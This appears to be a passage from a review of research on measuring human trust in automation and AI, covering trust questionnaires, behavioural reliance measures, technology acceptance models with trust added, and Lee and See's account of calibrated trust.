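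Jian and colleagues used some judgment to turn groups of words into statements. For example, they turned a group containing "reliability", "honesty", "friendship" and "love" into "The system is reliable". Only ten people supplied the similarity ratings for automated systems, and nobody in the three studies used the finished scale to rate a machine. Jian and colleagues called it a proposed scale and said researchers should test it by making a system worse and checking whether both ratings and use declined.

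They also concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, because the two sets of word ratings had a correlation of about −0.95. But this correlation only shows that words rated close to trust, such as "loyalty", tended to be rated far from distrust. It doesn't measure people's attitudes to a machine. A person could both trust and distrust the same machine, just as people can agree that love and hate are opposites and still feel both towards someone.

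### Other questionnaires

Kohn and colleagues, in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), found 30 measures of trust in automation, including questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals. The most common was a questionnaire that researchers had written themselves, often with a single question. Different scales may also measure different things. When Yamani, Long and colleagues compared trust scales, they found two distinct trust constructs (*Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, 2024).

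Madsen and Gregor designed their trust scale in 2000 for intelligent decision aids. It has five questions on each of five topics: whether users understand the system, consider it technically competent, consider it reliable, have faith in it and feel attached to it. The Jian scale has no questions about attachment. Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short guide to the method, describes the emotional parts as the strongest indicators of trust, but adds that nobody had yet reported a full validation of the scale.

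Malle and Ullman's multidimensional measure, designed for robots, separates trust in a machine's performance from trust in its moral qualities. For each of its 16 questions, people can answer that the quality does not apply. This option helps with the problem of motives in the ability, benevolence and integrity model, because people who think a pump cannot be sincere don't have to rate its sincerity. But it also makes averages harder to compare, because the people who rate a machine's moral qualities may be those most inclined to see it as a moral agent.

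### Whether the Jian scale gives one score or two

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the Jian scale skews answers towards positive ratings and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. This bias matters less when researchers compare two systems on the same scale than when they treat an average of 5 out of 7 as proof that people trust a system.

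Researchers usually reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score, which makes sense only if trust and distrust are opposites. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with 1,485 US adults in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated car. One of the two systems performed well and the other failed. For example, the good chatbot said that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, and the bad one said that the sky is brown. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, so the scale detected the difference.

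A statistical model with a single trust factor met none of the researchers' three main standards for fitting the data, while a model with separate factors for trust and distrust met two. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, partly because of the contrast between good and bad systems. Among people who saw systems of the same quality, the correlation was about −0.5, according to a rough calculation from the published figures.

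A single score can therefore hide differences between users. Someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but not to find references might give every statement on the scale a 6, while a newcomer with no strong opinion might give every statement a 2. After the distrust statements are reverse-scored, their scores are 4.3 and 3.7, both near the midpoint, although the first user has mixed experience and the newcomer has none. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust separately, especially for generative AI.

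The researchers acknowledge that the two factors may still come partly from the wording, because people sometimes misread negative statements, which can make those statements group together. They note that positive emotions were more closely related to trust (0.41) than to distrust (−0.17), while negative emotions were more closely related to distrust. But a general habit of giving high ratings would produce the same pattern. Reporting two scores is safer either way, since anyone can combine them later.

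### A three-question version

A twelve-question trust scale is too long to use in the middle of a task, so McGrath, Lack and colleagues shortened one in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). They first tested the full scale on 540 people, who read about systems such as a self-driving car and a medical app. They then chose three of the best-performing statements: the user is confident in the AI assistant, the assistant is reliable, and the user can trust it.

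In another study, 182 people read about an assistant that had found them either a good phone plan or a bad one. On the full scale, average trust was 5.05 after the good plan and 3.45 after the bad one. The gap was wider on the short scale, where the averages were 5.22 and 2.66. Short-scale scores also differed when the assistant's fault was listing sponsored plans first without saying so.

However, the short scale cannot show why trust is low. It has no statements about distrust or integrity, so a user who thinks the assistant is incompetent and one who thinks it is dishonest could give identical answers. The tests also relied on written scenarios, and McGrath and colleagues asked people whether they would follow the assistant but did not observe whether they did.

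### Measuring what people do

The simplest behavioural measure for advice is how often people switch to it. If a person first disagrees with an AI on 20 questions and adopts its answer on 12 of them, her switch rate is 60%. For numerical estimates, researchers can measure partial movement with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

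In their experiments on algorithm appreciation, Logg and colleagues measured the weight people gave to advice by how far they moved their estimates towards it. For example, a woman guesses that a used car is worth £8,000, an AI values it at £10,000, and she settles on £8,500. She has moved £500 of the £2,000 difference towards the advice, so its weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

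The formula does not work if the advice equals the first estimate, and it exaggerates small changes when the two are close. If the woman's first guess had been £9,900 and she had then lowered it to £9,800, the weight would be −1. Averages can also mislead. A mean of 0.5 may describe a group who all moved halfway towards the AI's advice, or one in which half adopted the advice and half ignored it. A high weight is good only if the advice is better than the person's own estimate.

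Researchers also use eye trackers to measure how often people check on a machine. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and this kind of monitoring, so people who trusted automation more tended to watch it less. The average comes from only two studies, with 41 participants in total.

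### How closely trust and reliance go together

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both trust and dependence, its term for reliance in the broad sense, and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". A similar review in Patton's dissertation lists 25 correlations, which average 0.15. At that average, trust would account for about 2% of the variation in reliance. If both have roughly bell-shaped distributions, about 55% of people with above-average trust would also show above-average reliance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

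The individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from one of Muir and Moray's two experiments, which had six participants. Their other experiment gave −0.16. Weighting Patton's figures by the number of participants raises the average only to 0.16, so such small samples do not explain why it is low.

Trust predicts what people say they would do much better than it predicts what they actually do. In the first two studies by McGrath and colleagues, models that included trust ratings explained at least 70% of the variation in people's intentions to follow each AI system. But participants risked nothing by saying they would follow a system. They also rated their trust and their intentions in one sitting, and rating "I can trust the system" is similar to rating whether one would follow its recommendation.

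Making automation more reliable tends to raise both trust and reliance, though Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance. Some studies also suggest that reliability affects use partly through trust. These findings are compatible with a low correlation between trust and reliance across people. If a better system raises everyone's trust and use, the group averages will rise together, even if the most trusting individuals are not the heaviest users.

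Some of the weakness may come from how trust is measured. One person's 5 may reflect the same level of trust as another's 3. Everyone in an experiment also often uses the same system, so there is less real variation in trust to detect. The 0.15 may therefore understate how much a change in one person's trust affects that person's behaviour.

### Why people's use may not follow their trust

High workload can make people rely on a machine regardless of how much they trust it. An operator with too much to do may accept a warning system's judgment because she has no time to check it. In one study that Patton describes, trust fell as workload rose. Lower trust would normally lead people to look at the automated task more, but they looked at it less. In another study, they looked less while their trust stayed the same. In Patton's own experiments, people had to detect hostile ships, and the workload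 they perceived affected their use of automation.

People who trust a machine equally may rely on it differently because they differ in self-confidence, as Lee and Moray's work showed, or in their freedom to refuse it. If a hospital requires a pharmacist to use an automated checker, her distrust will not appear in the record of how often she used it. It may appear as stress, or as extra checking that takes time from other work.

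Studies can miss even a perfect link between trust and reliance if they measure the two over different periods. Most measure trust only at the end of a session but count reliance over the whole session. Suppose a student follows a good adviser for 30 questions, then sees it fail and ignores it for the last 10. She finishes with low trust and a reliance rate of 75%. Another student ignores a poor adviser for 30 questions, then follows it for the last 10 after it improves. He finishes with high trust and a reliance rate of 25%. Both relied on the adviser exactly when they trusted it, but comparing their final trust with their overall reliance would suggest that trust reduces reliance.

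Asking people to rate their trust repeatedly can show how it changes during a task. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people each did 40 memory tests with an automated aid and rated their trust after every test. But frequent questions can interrupt the task and change how people behave, which is the main argument for very short scales.

A general question about trust may also be too broad to predict a specific behaviour. Patton's table includes work by Huegli and colleagues in which trust had correlations as low as −0.22 with compliance (acting on an alarm) and as high as 0.20 with reliance in the narrow sense (taking no action when the alarm is silent).

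### What questionnaires can test

Trust is an attitude, so a questionnaire is a reasonable way to test what causes it, and behaviour alone would be a poor substitute. But a study that uses only a questionnaire has not tested whether trust leads people to use a machine. For example, a friendlier voice might raise trust in an assistant by half a standard deviation, which is a fairly large effect. If the voice affects reliance only through trust, and the correlation of 0.15 between trust and reliance is causal, reliance should rise by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The voice might also affect reliance in some way that trust ratings don't measure.

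This limits the evidence for models that researchers have tested mainly with ratings and intentions, including Wang and Benbasat's model of shopping advisers. Many experiments may not create the conditions for trust. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a survey of research methods, found that studies did not fully build vulnerability into their tasks. A stronger test would give participants something to lose, vary the quality of the advice, and record their trust and their choices at the same points in the task.

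## Technology acceptance models with trust added

Information systems researchers study why people take up new software. They usually survey people about their beliefs about the software and whether they intend to use it, as Wang and Benbasat did with their shopping adviser, and estimate how strongly each belief is related to that intention. The best-known model of this kind originally left out trust. Researchers added it when people began to buy from online shops, and later applied the extended model to AI.

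### Usefulness and ease of use

Davis (1985) proposed the technology acceptance model in a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems*, to explain how a system's characteristics affect whether people accept it. The model has two main beliefs. *Perceived usefulness* is how much a person thinks the technology will help with a task, and *perceived ease of use* is how little effort she expects it to take. According to a review by Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023), *Technology Acceptance Model*, the two beliefs determine a person's intention to use the technology, and that intention predicts whether she accepts it.

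The technology acceptance model comes from the same work by Ajzen and Fishbein that Lee and See used to separate trust from reliance. Some versions place an attitude between beliefs and intention, but most studies leave it out.

Usefulness seems to matter more than ease of use in whether people use a technology. For example, an accountant may put up with an awkward program because it does her tax calculations. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, found in two studies that usefulness was more closely related to use than ease of use was. Ease of use had a correlation of 0.45 with current use in one study and 0.59 with future use in the other. The analysis also suggested that ease of use may increase use mainly by making a system seem more useful.

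Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, followed people over 14 weeks. By the end, usefulness explained more than half of the variation in their intentions to use the technology, and the small effect of ease of use had faded. Intention correlated with use at 0.63, accounting for about 40% of the variation in use.

In 2003, Venkatesh, Morris, Davis and Davis combined this model with seven others in the *unified theory of acceptance and use of technology*, or UTAUT. In UTAUT, three factors shape people's intention to use a technology. Performance expectancy and effort expectancy are close to the earlier model's usefulness and ease of use. The third is social influence, such as a manager's wish that staff use a program. Practical support, such as training, affects use directly. The strength of these effects depends on factors such as age, experience and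 whether people have a choice.

UTAUT also leaves out trust. This may matter little for office software, since employees using their firm's word processor seldom have to worry about paying for something and not receiving it.

### Trust in an online shop

An online shopper deals with both a website and the business behind it. *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping* (Gefen, Karahanna and Straub, 2003) therefore combined beliefs about the website's usefulness and ease of use with trust in the seller. The researchers gave a questionnaire to 400 business students and kept the 213 responses from those who had bought books or CDs online. These students rated the last online shop they had bought from. Trust meant believing that the shop was honest, well-meaning, competent and predictable. The researchers excluded trust in the website because they thought a technology could not have integrity or benevolence.

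They estimated a *path coefficient* for each causal link in their model. This is the expected difference in one variable, in standard deviations, when another is one standard deviation higher and the other causes stay the same. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. The coefficient from trust to intention was 0.26. Suppose two students found a shop's website equally useful and easy to use, but one trusted the shop more by one standard deviation. The model would predict that that student's intention to use the website was 0.26 standard deviations stronger. In this sample, that is roughly 0.4 points more intention for 1.2 points more trust, both on seven-point scales.

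Trust could also strengthen intention by making the website seem more useful, since a quick checkout is worth little to a shopper who doubts that her book will arrive. The coefficient from trust to usefulness was 0.26, and the one from usefulness to intention was 0.40. Multiplying them gives the *indirect effect*:

0.26 × 0.40 = 0.10

Adding the direct effect of 0.26 brings trust's total effect on intention to 0.36. Ease of use had a direct effect of 0.25, but it was also linked to usefulness (0.55) and trust (0.28). Including these indirect routes, its total effect on intention was 0.57, larger than that of trust or usefulness.

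Trust, usefulness and ease together explained 61% of the variation in intention. Based on a calculation from the published correlations, usefulness and ease alone would explain about 57%, so trust adds about four percentage points. Leaving out usefulness would lower the figure by about eight points, and leaving out ease by about three. Gefen and colleagues describe trust as equal in importance to the two original beliefs. That is reasonable for ease, but usefulness contributes more than trust does.

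The intention questions also make it hard to tell what trust predicted. One was whether the student would give the shop her credit card details, and the other was whether she would give it the information it needed to serve her well. Doing either would make her vulnerable to the shop. Gefen and colleagues acknowledge that their "intended behavior" corresponds to what Mayer and colleagues call trust, and that their "trust" corresponds to the judgments that produce it. A supporter of Mayer's model could therefore read the result as evidence about the causes of trust rather than its effects.

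The study also found that the strongest influences on trust in a shop were safeguards such as guarantees (0.37) and a website that worked in the usual way (0.33). A belief that the shop had nothing to gain by cheating had a smaller effect (0.18). Familiarity with the shop had no separate effect once the analysis included the other three factors.

### Trust and perceived risk

Pavlou (2003), in *Consumer Acceptance of Electronic Commerce*, added perceived risk. In his first study, 103 students spent ten minutes finding out how to buy something online, without buying it, and then completed a questionnaire. Some visited Amazon, some visited a retailer they knew, and the rest answered about online retailers in general. For the second study, he emailed 2,000 consumers and received 155 responses, each about a retailer the respondent chose.

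| Path | Gefen and colleagues, 213 students | Pavlou, 103 students | Pavlou, 155 consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust to intention | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Usefulness to intention | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Ease to intention | 0.25 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.12 |
| Risk to intention | not included | −0.31 | −0.11 |
| Trust to usefulness | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Ease to usefulness | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
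| Ease to trust | 0.28 | not included | not included |
| Trust to ease | not included | 0.34 | 0.64 |

In Pavlou's model, people who trust a retailer see less risk in buying from it, and people who see less risk are more willing to buy. Both coefficients are negative, so trust has a positive indirect effect on willingness to buy, which was about 0.07 (−0.63 × −0.11) among the consumers. In Mayer and colleagues' model, by contrast, trust has to exceed perceived risk rather than reduce it.

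Pavlou's model explained 64% of the variation in the students' intentions. Trust had the largest direct effect among the consumers but not among the students. Pavlou attributes the difference to the more realistic setting of the second study, though some of it could be due to chance because the samples were small.

The last two rows of the table show a disagreement about cause and effect. Gefen and colleagues assumed that an easy-to-use website creates trust, because it suggests that the shop has invested in its customers and has nothing to hide. Pavlou assumed that trust makes a website seem easier to use. Both found a significant coefficient in the direction they had assumed, which is usual when two ratings are strongly correlated.

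The assumed direction of the link between ease and trust affects which belief seems most important. If Gefen and colleagues had reversed the link and found the same coefficient of 0.28, the total effect of trust would have risen from 0.36 to 0.50 and that of ease would have fallen from 0.57 to 0.47, making trust seem more important than ease. They acknowledge that a survey taken at one time can support causal claims only through theory. An experiment could help by giving some shoppers a clumsier version of the same website and checking whether they trust the shop less.

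### Adding feedback from experience

Gefen and Pavlou both treat trust as something people have before they decide. Human factors researchers had long known that using a machine also changes trust. Ghazizadeh, Lee and Boyle combined the two traditions in 2012 in the *automation acceptance model*. John Lee had earlier modelled trust in the juice plant with Moray.

The automation acceptance model keeps usefulness, ease of use, attitude, intention and actual use. It adds trust and *compatibility*, which is how well the automation suits the user, the task and the situation. It also adds feedback, so experience with the automation can change the beliefs that led to its use.

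Suppose a driver buys a car that can keep itself in its lane. She trusts the system moderately and tries it on a motorway, where it works well. Her trust rises, and she starts to find the system useful on long journeys. Then it stops detecting the lane markings in heavy rain. She may trust it less in general, or she may decide that it is compatible with dry motorways but not with wet ones. Either way, she will have different beliefs when she next decides whether to use it.

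A single survey cannot test this feedback, because it cannot show whether trust led to use or use led to trust. Researchers would need to measure trust and use several times, and ideally change the system's performance in between. Lee and Moray's equations and Gao and Lee's cycle describe this process in more detail, but for operators in laboratory simulations. The automation acceptance model covers more of the reasons people might choose a product in ordinary life, but it is less exact about how fast trust changes.

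### Surveys about AI

Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, applied the extended model to AI in two surveys. College students answered the first, about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and a representative sample of the US population answered the second, about smart technologies in general. In both, people who trusted the technology more were more willing to use it, and trust affected this willingness through perceived usefulness and attitude.

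In the second survey, Choung and colleagues grouped the trust questions by how similarly people answered them. They found two kinds of trust rather than the three judgments of ability, benevolence and integrity. *Human-like trust* concerned the values and ethics behind the technology, and *functionality trust* concerned qualities such as its competence and reliability. Both were related to intention in a similar way, but functionality trust had the larger total effect.

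Some of that difference may come from overlap between functionality trust and usefulness. Thinking that a voice assistant is competent is nearly the same as thinking that it is useful, which isn't true of thinking that its makers are ethical. Gefen and colleagues had less of this problem because they asked about trust in a shop and the usefulness of its website. The two beliefs are harder to separate when people are trusting the technology itself.

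An early survey about generative AI shows how much the choice of outcome matters. *Investigating the Impact of User Trust on the Adoption and Use of ChatGPT* (Choudhury and Shamszare, 2023) surveyed 607 US adults in February and March 2023. All of them already used ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, at least once a month. Respondents rated seven statements about trust and three about intention on a four-point scale, and reported how often they used ChatGPT.

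Trust explained 50.5% of the variation in intention, with a path coefficient of 0.711. But trust and intention together explained only 9.8% of the variation in how often people used ChatGPT. The coefficient to use was 0.221 from trust and 0.114 from intention. The indirect effect of trust through intention was therefore 0.711 × 0.114, or 0.08, and its total effect was 0.30. (Choudhury and Shamszare give 0.302 as the direct effect and 0.113 as the indirect one, but these figures match the total effect and the path from intention to use.)

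A total effect of 0.30 means that trust alone would explain about 9.1% of the variation in use. Adding intention raises this by less than one percentage point. This is a poor result for a model in which intention is meant to lead to use, but the survey did not test that claim well. Two of the three intention statements were about using ChatGPT for health questions and making decisions based on its recommendations, so someone who used it every day for entertainment might disagree with both.

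The strong link between trust and intention is also partly due to wording. Choudhury and Shamszare defined trust as willingness to take chances based on ChatGPT's recommendations, which is almost the same as the intention statement "I am willing to take decisions based on the recommendations provided by ChatGPT". They checked whether people had answered the trust and intention statements differently enough to treat the two sets as separate. The overlap was 0.896, just below their cutoff of 0.90, but the margin of error ran from 0.827 to 0.962, so the two sets may be too similar.

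The model also left out usefulness and ease of use, although participants named these and accessibility as the most important reasons for using ChatGPT, with trustworthiness fourth. Leaving out related beliefs can make trust look more influential than it is. In Gefen and colleagues' data, the coefficient of trust on intention was 0.26, but it would have been 0.62 if trust had been the only predictor.

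Choudhury and Shamszare conclude that trust is critical to the adoption of ChatGPT, but they surveyed only people who had already adopted it. They could not compare these users with people who had never tried it, or had tried it once and given up. A survey of regular users will underestimate the effect of trust if distrust keeps people away altogether. It also cannot show whether most people who stay away do so because they have no use for a chatbot.

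### Ratings from the same questionnaire

People who give high ratings to one statement often give high ratings to others, whether from habit or because they like the product in general. This can create or strengthen correlations between answers in the same questionnaire, a problem known as *common method variance*. If the true correlation between trust and intention were 0.4, but a fifth of the variation in each set of ratings came from the same tendency to give high scores, the observed correlation would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. Trust would then seem to explain 27% of the variation in intention instead of 16%.

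Both teams that studied online shopping acknowledge this risk. Pavlou replies that common method variance usually makes measures hard to separate, but his main measures were clearly distinct. Gefen and colleagues likewise found that their model fit much worse when any two measures were treated as one. These checks are good evidence that people could tell trust from usefulness, but weaker evidence that the correlations were not inflated. In the example above, the shared tendency raises the correlation considerably, to 0.52, which is still well below the level at which two measures become indistinguishable.

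A factual question about behaviour should be less affected by this problem than another opinion rating. Among Pavlou's consumers, trust correlated at 0.67 with intention but only 0.35 with the transactions they reported, so it accounted for 45% of the variation in intention and 12% of the variation in behaviour. The ChatGPT survey shows a similar drop. Part of the drop probably reflects the general gap between attitudes and behaviour, since people may trust a shop but have nothing to buy.

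Pavlou measured behaviour because his first study had covered only intentions. The coefficient from intention to behaviour was 0.46. But the survey was taken at one time, so it recorded past behaviour, while the intention questions were about the future. The coefficient may partly reflect people planning to keep shopping where they had shopped before. Pavlou says the relationship needs further testing over time.

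Researchers have tested the original technology acceptance model against records of use. *Understanding Information Technology Usage* compared it with two other models, using survey answers from 786 students who might use a computer centre and records of 3,780 visits over 12 weeks. All three models fitted the data well and explained behaviour about equally. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* also measured how much people actually used an email system instead of relying on their own reports. Both studies support the claim that beliefs about usefulness and ease of use can predict behaviour, but neither tested trust, so they don't show whether adding it improves the prediction.

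### Acceptance and appropriate use

The technology acceptance model was a response to disuse. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw hoped it would help managers reduce the problem of "underutilized computer technology". More use is generally a good outcome for a sound email system, but it may mean more misuse when the system is a chatbot that gives medical advice.

Choudhury and Shamszare warn against relying too much on ChatGPT for health advice. But their model counts willingness to use it for health questions towards intention, and they did not measure whether its answers were correct. A participant who followed good advice and one who followed bad advice would have given the same survey answers. If the chatbot became less accurate and nobody noticed, people's trust, intentions and use could all stay the same, along with every coefficient in the model.

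A defender could reasonably reply that the model is meant to predict whether people will accept a system, not to judge whether they should. This is fair as long as researchers do not treat a strong effect of trust as a reason to increase trust. Gefen and colleagues advise shops to build trust with guarantees and seals of approval. These measures help customers if the shop is honest, as the shops in their study happened to be, but they could also help a dishonest shop attract customers.

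## Lee and See's model of purpose, process and performance

In their 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See advised designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. Their model describes what information people can base trust on, how they turn that information into trust, and how their trust then affects what they learn next.

### Three kinds of information

Lee and See sort information about automation into three types. *Performance* is what the system does and how reliably. *Process* is how the system works. *Purpose* is why its designers built it. Suppose an analyst is deciding whether to let a chatbot correct her spreadsheet formulas. She has performance information if she knows how many of its last 20 corrections worked. She has process information if she can see that it tests each formula before returning it, and purpose information if she knows that its makers built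 it for spreadsheet work.

John Lee and Moray had already named these three bases of trust in 1992. Lee and See showed that older accounts, most of them about trust between people, fit under the same headings:

| | Performance | Process | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber, on expectations | Technical competence | Persistence | Fiduciary responsibility |
| Rempel and colleagues, on couples | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
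| Zuboff, on workers and new technology | Trial and error | Understanding | Leap of faith |
| Mayer and colleagues, on people at work | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |

*Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) explains that, under purpose, the designer's intention replaces benevolence. Lee and Moray's papers came out before Mayer's, so *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) is wrong to describe Lee and Moray as adapting purpose, process and performance from Mayer's ability, integrity and benevolence.

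Some of the matches are loose. Barber's persistence, which concerns the natural and moral order, has little to do with how a particular machine works. Integrity is also hard to place, because Lee and See match it with process, whereas McKnight and colleagues replaced it with reliability, which Lee and See count as performance.

Purpose has two meanings in the review: whether people are using the automation for what its designers intended, and whether it serves the user's interests, which corresponds to benevolence. Automation can satisfy the first without the second. A shopping adviser that steers customers towards expensive products may be doing exactly what its designers intended, and a customer who knows this understands its purpose and has good reason to distrust it.

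People also infer one kind of information from another. If the analyst knows that the chatbot's makers built it for spreadsheets, she may expect it to perform well on them before she has seen it do so. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when such inferences conflict with what people observe. They also expect trust to be more stable when it is based on several kinds of information. If the analyst knows only that the last 20 corrections worked, one failure may greatly reduce her trust. If she also understands why the chatbot failed, she may go on trusting it with other formulas.

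Operators seem to distinguish the three bases. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, participants rated the juice plant on a separate scale for each one. Changes in the plant's performance affected the performance ratings more than the other two, while the presence of a fault affected the process ratings most.

### How information becomes trust

In Lee and See's account, people can turn information into trust by reasoning, by analogy or through feeling.

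The *analytic* route is reasoning from evidence. The analyst might count the chatbot's errors, estimate that it gets four out of five formulas right, and weigh the harm a mistake could do against the time she would save. Lee and See think this kind of reasoning better describes how much people should trust a system than how they actually come to trust it, because even experts seldom make such calculations.

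The *analogical* route relies on categories, rules and reputation. People trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the profession. Similarly, the analyst might trust the chatbot because her firm has approved it or a colleague recommends it. Reputation can even outweigh experience. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. This kind of trust is fragile because it depends on the category or rule still applying. For example, when a binding contract had defined people's roles, they trusted each other substantially less once the contract was gone.

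The *affective* route works through feeling. The analyst may become uneasy about an answer before she can say what is wrong with it. Lee and See regard trust as ultimately a feeling, though reasoning and analogy contribute to it, and they hold that feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse. Part of their evidence comes from a gambling task in which healthy people showed a bodily stress response and began to avoid risky choices before they consciously recognised the risk. People with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, who could still reason but had impaired emotions, did much worse. This is good evidence that feelings guide decisions in general, but the task did not test trust in machines.

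A display can also change trust without giving people any information about a system's quality. In one study, a research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one. In another, more realistic images made people trust and rely more on an aid that pointed out possible targets. A designer could therefore raise trust in a poor system just by improving the pictures. For the same reason, Lee and See want designers to check whether human-like features, such as a conversational voice, create false expectations.

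### The loop from trust to new information

What people do with a system affects what they learn about it, so Lee and See drew their model as a loop. For the analyst, it runs as follows:

1. The chatbot displays a corrected formula, perhaps with an explanation. She may also hear about the chatbot from colleagues.
2. From this information she forms beliefs about its performance, process and purpose, and those beliefs shape her trust.
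3. Her trust combines with her self-confidence, her workload, the risk she perceives and the effort of using the chatbot. Together they determine whether she intends to use it.
4. She acts on that intention if she can. She may run out of time, or set the chatbot up wrongly.
5. The chatbot does the work, and how well it does so depends partly on conditions such as how messy the spreadsheet is. The result gives her new information, and the loop begins again.

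As with the pump in the milk plant, if she stops using the chatbot she gets no new results, so she may never learn that it has improved. Other parts of the model suggest that a colleague's recommendation or a display of the chatbot's recent accuracy could change her mind. So could what Lee and See call exploratory behaviour, in which people accept worse results for a while to learn how a system behaves.

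The loop can also turn a small difference in trust between people into a large one. For example, two analysts might both rate their self-confidence at 60 out of 100, but one rates her trust in the chatbot at 62 and the other at 58. The first tries it, sees it work and trusts it more, while the second never tries it. Lee and See suggest that this may be why people differ so much in trust, and why operators often settle into fully automatic or fully manual control.

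Some evidence from driving fits this account. When a system was unreliable at first and then improved, people still trusted it and relied on it less than they otherwise would have. However, a lasting first impression could have the same effect even on people who never stopped using the system.

Excessive trust can sustain itself too, because people check automation less when they trust it more, as Muir and Moray found. One remedy is to return the task to people occasionally. In a flight simulation, some participants took over an automated engine-monitoring task for ten minutes. They were substantially better at detecting later failures of the automation than when the task stayed automated throughout.

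### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use several terms for how well trust matches what a system can do. *Calibration* is whether the level of trust fits the system's capability. Overtrust is too much trust for that capability, and distrust is too little. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. *Functional specificity* is whether a person trusts each function separately, and *temporal specificity* is whether their trust adjusts as capability changes over time or between situations.

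Suppose the analyst also asks the chatbot to find references for her reports, and it gets 80% of formulas right but only 50% of references. She would get 60% of each right on her own, and she knows this. She uses the chatbot for a task whenever she trusts it more than herself. The table shows how she would do on 100 formulas and 100 references with different levels of trust.

| Her trust | In its formulas | In its references | What she gives the chatbot | Correct out of 200 |
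|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches its accuracy | 80% | 50% | Formulas only | 140 |
| No functional specificity | 65% | 65% | Both | 130 |
| Poor resolution | 67% | 63% | Both | 130 |
| Overtrust | 95% | 65% | Both | 130 |
| Distrust | 55% | 25% | Neither | 120 |

With no functional specificity, her trust matches the chatbot's overall accuracy of 65%. A questionnaire about the chatbot as a whole would show perfect calibration, yet she would still give it the references, which she does better herself. With poor resolution, she knows which task the chatbot does better, but a 30-point difference in its accuracy changes her trust by only four points. With distrust, she sees the full difference between the tasks, but her trust is 25 points too low for both.

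The example also illustrates Lee and See's point that complex algorithms may perform better but be harder to understand, so a simpler system can sometimes produce better results overall. If another chatbot got only 75% of formulas right but declined to look for references, the analyst would use it for formulas and get 135 answers right, more than she gets by giving both tasks to the better chatbot.

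Real people's judgments can be similarly coarse. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2020) had 400 people play an online game with a simulated drone. In each round, participants could let the drone choose where to search for targets, or give up points to control it themselves. Some had a capable drone, which always succeeded in clear weather and succeeded in 83% of searches in rain and 66% in thunderstorms. Others had a poor one, which succeeded in 66% of searches in clear weather and always failed in rain or storms. On average, participants rated the capable drone's capability at 52 out of 100 and the poor one's at 29. That is a narrow gap for such different machines, though each participant saw only one drone and five searches. A cautious drone also tended to avoid the weather in which it would have failed.

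Participants then judged the drone on mapping, which needed the same photography skill as searching, and on fire-fighting, which needed a different skill. They saw no results for either task. Those who believed they were working with a robot changed their ratings of its capability by an average of 14 points between searching and mapping, and by 17 points between searching and fire-fighting. They distinguished only slightly between the two skills and carried most of their opinion over to the unseen task. Something similar may happen with AI systems that do many jobs. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites a finding that people's early experiences shape what they expect of such a system, and that they revise these expectations cautiously from one task to the next.

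### Predictions and experiments

Lee and See hoped that their model would lead to more precise hypotheses. Several testable predictions follow from it:

- Information about performance, process or purpose should affect trust even if the other two stay the same.
- Trust should be more stable when it rests on more than one of them.
- Trust should fall when they conflict, for example when a system's behaviour contradicts its stated purpose.
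- Information about how a system's capability varies between tasks and situations should make trust more appropriate, whether or not it makes trust higher.
- If people can observe a system only by relying on it, small initial differences in trust should grow.

Performance has the most support. Many experiments have found that faults reduce trust, though not at a fixed rate. Lee and See report that trust may drop sharply once reliability falls below a threshold, but estimates of that threshold range from 60% to 90%. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), 320 people watched a video of a robot guard that checked visitors' credentials and used a nonlethal weapon on one of them. The robot's reliability affected both trust and perceived trustworthiness, while its stated intent affected perceived trustworthiness.

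Purpose seems to matter more when a machine has some freedom to act. In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024) found that people trusted a security robot more when it was described as having benevolent rather than self-protective intent. Their results suggested that intent may matter most when the robot has discretion over how to carry it out. This makes sense, because a gate that opens for every valid card cannot act on a motive. AI agents have much more discretion. *Assistant or Actor?* points out that someone whose agent sends an email has to judge whether it should have sent one at all, as well as whether the contents are correct.

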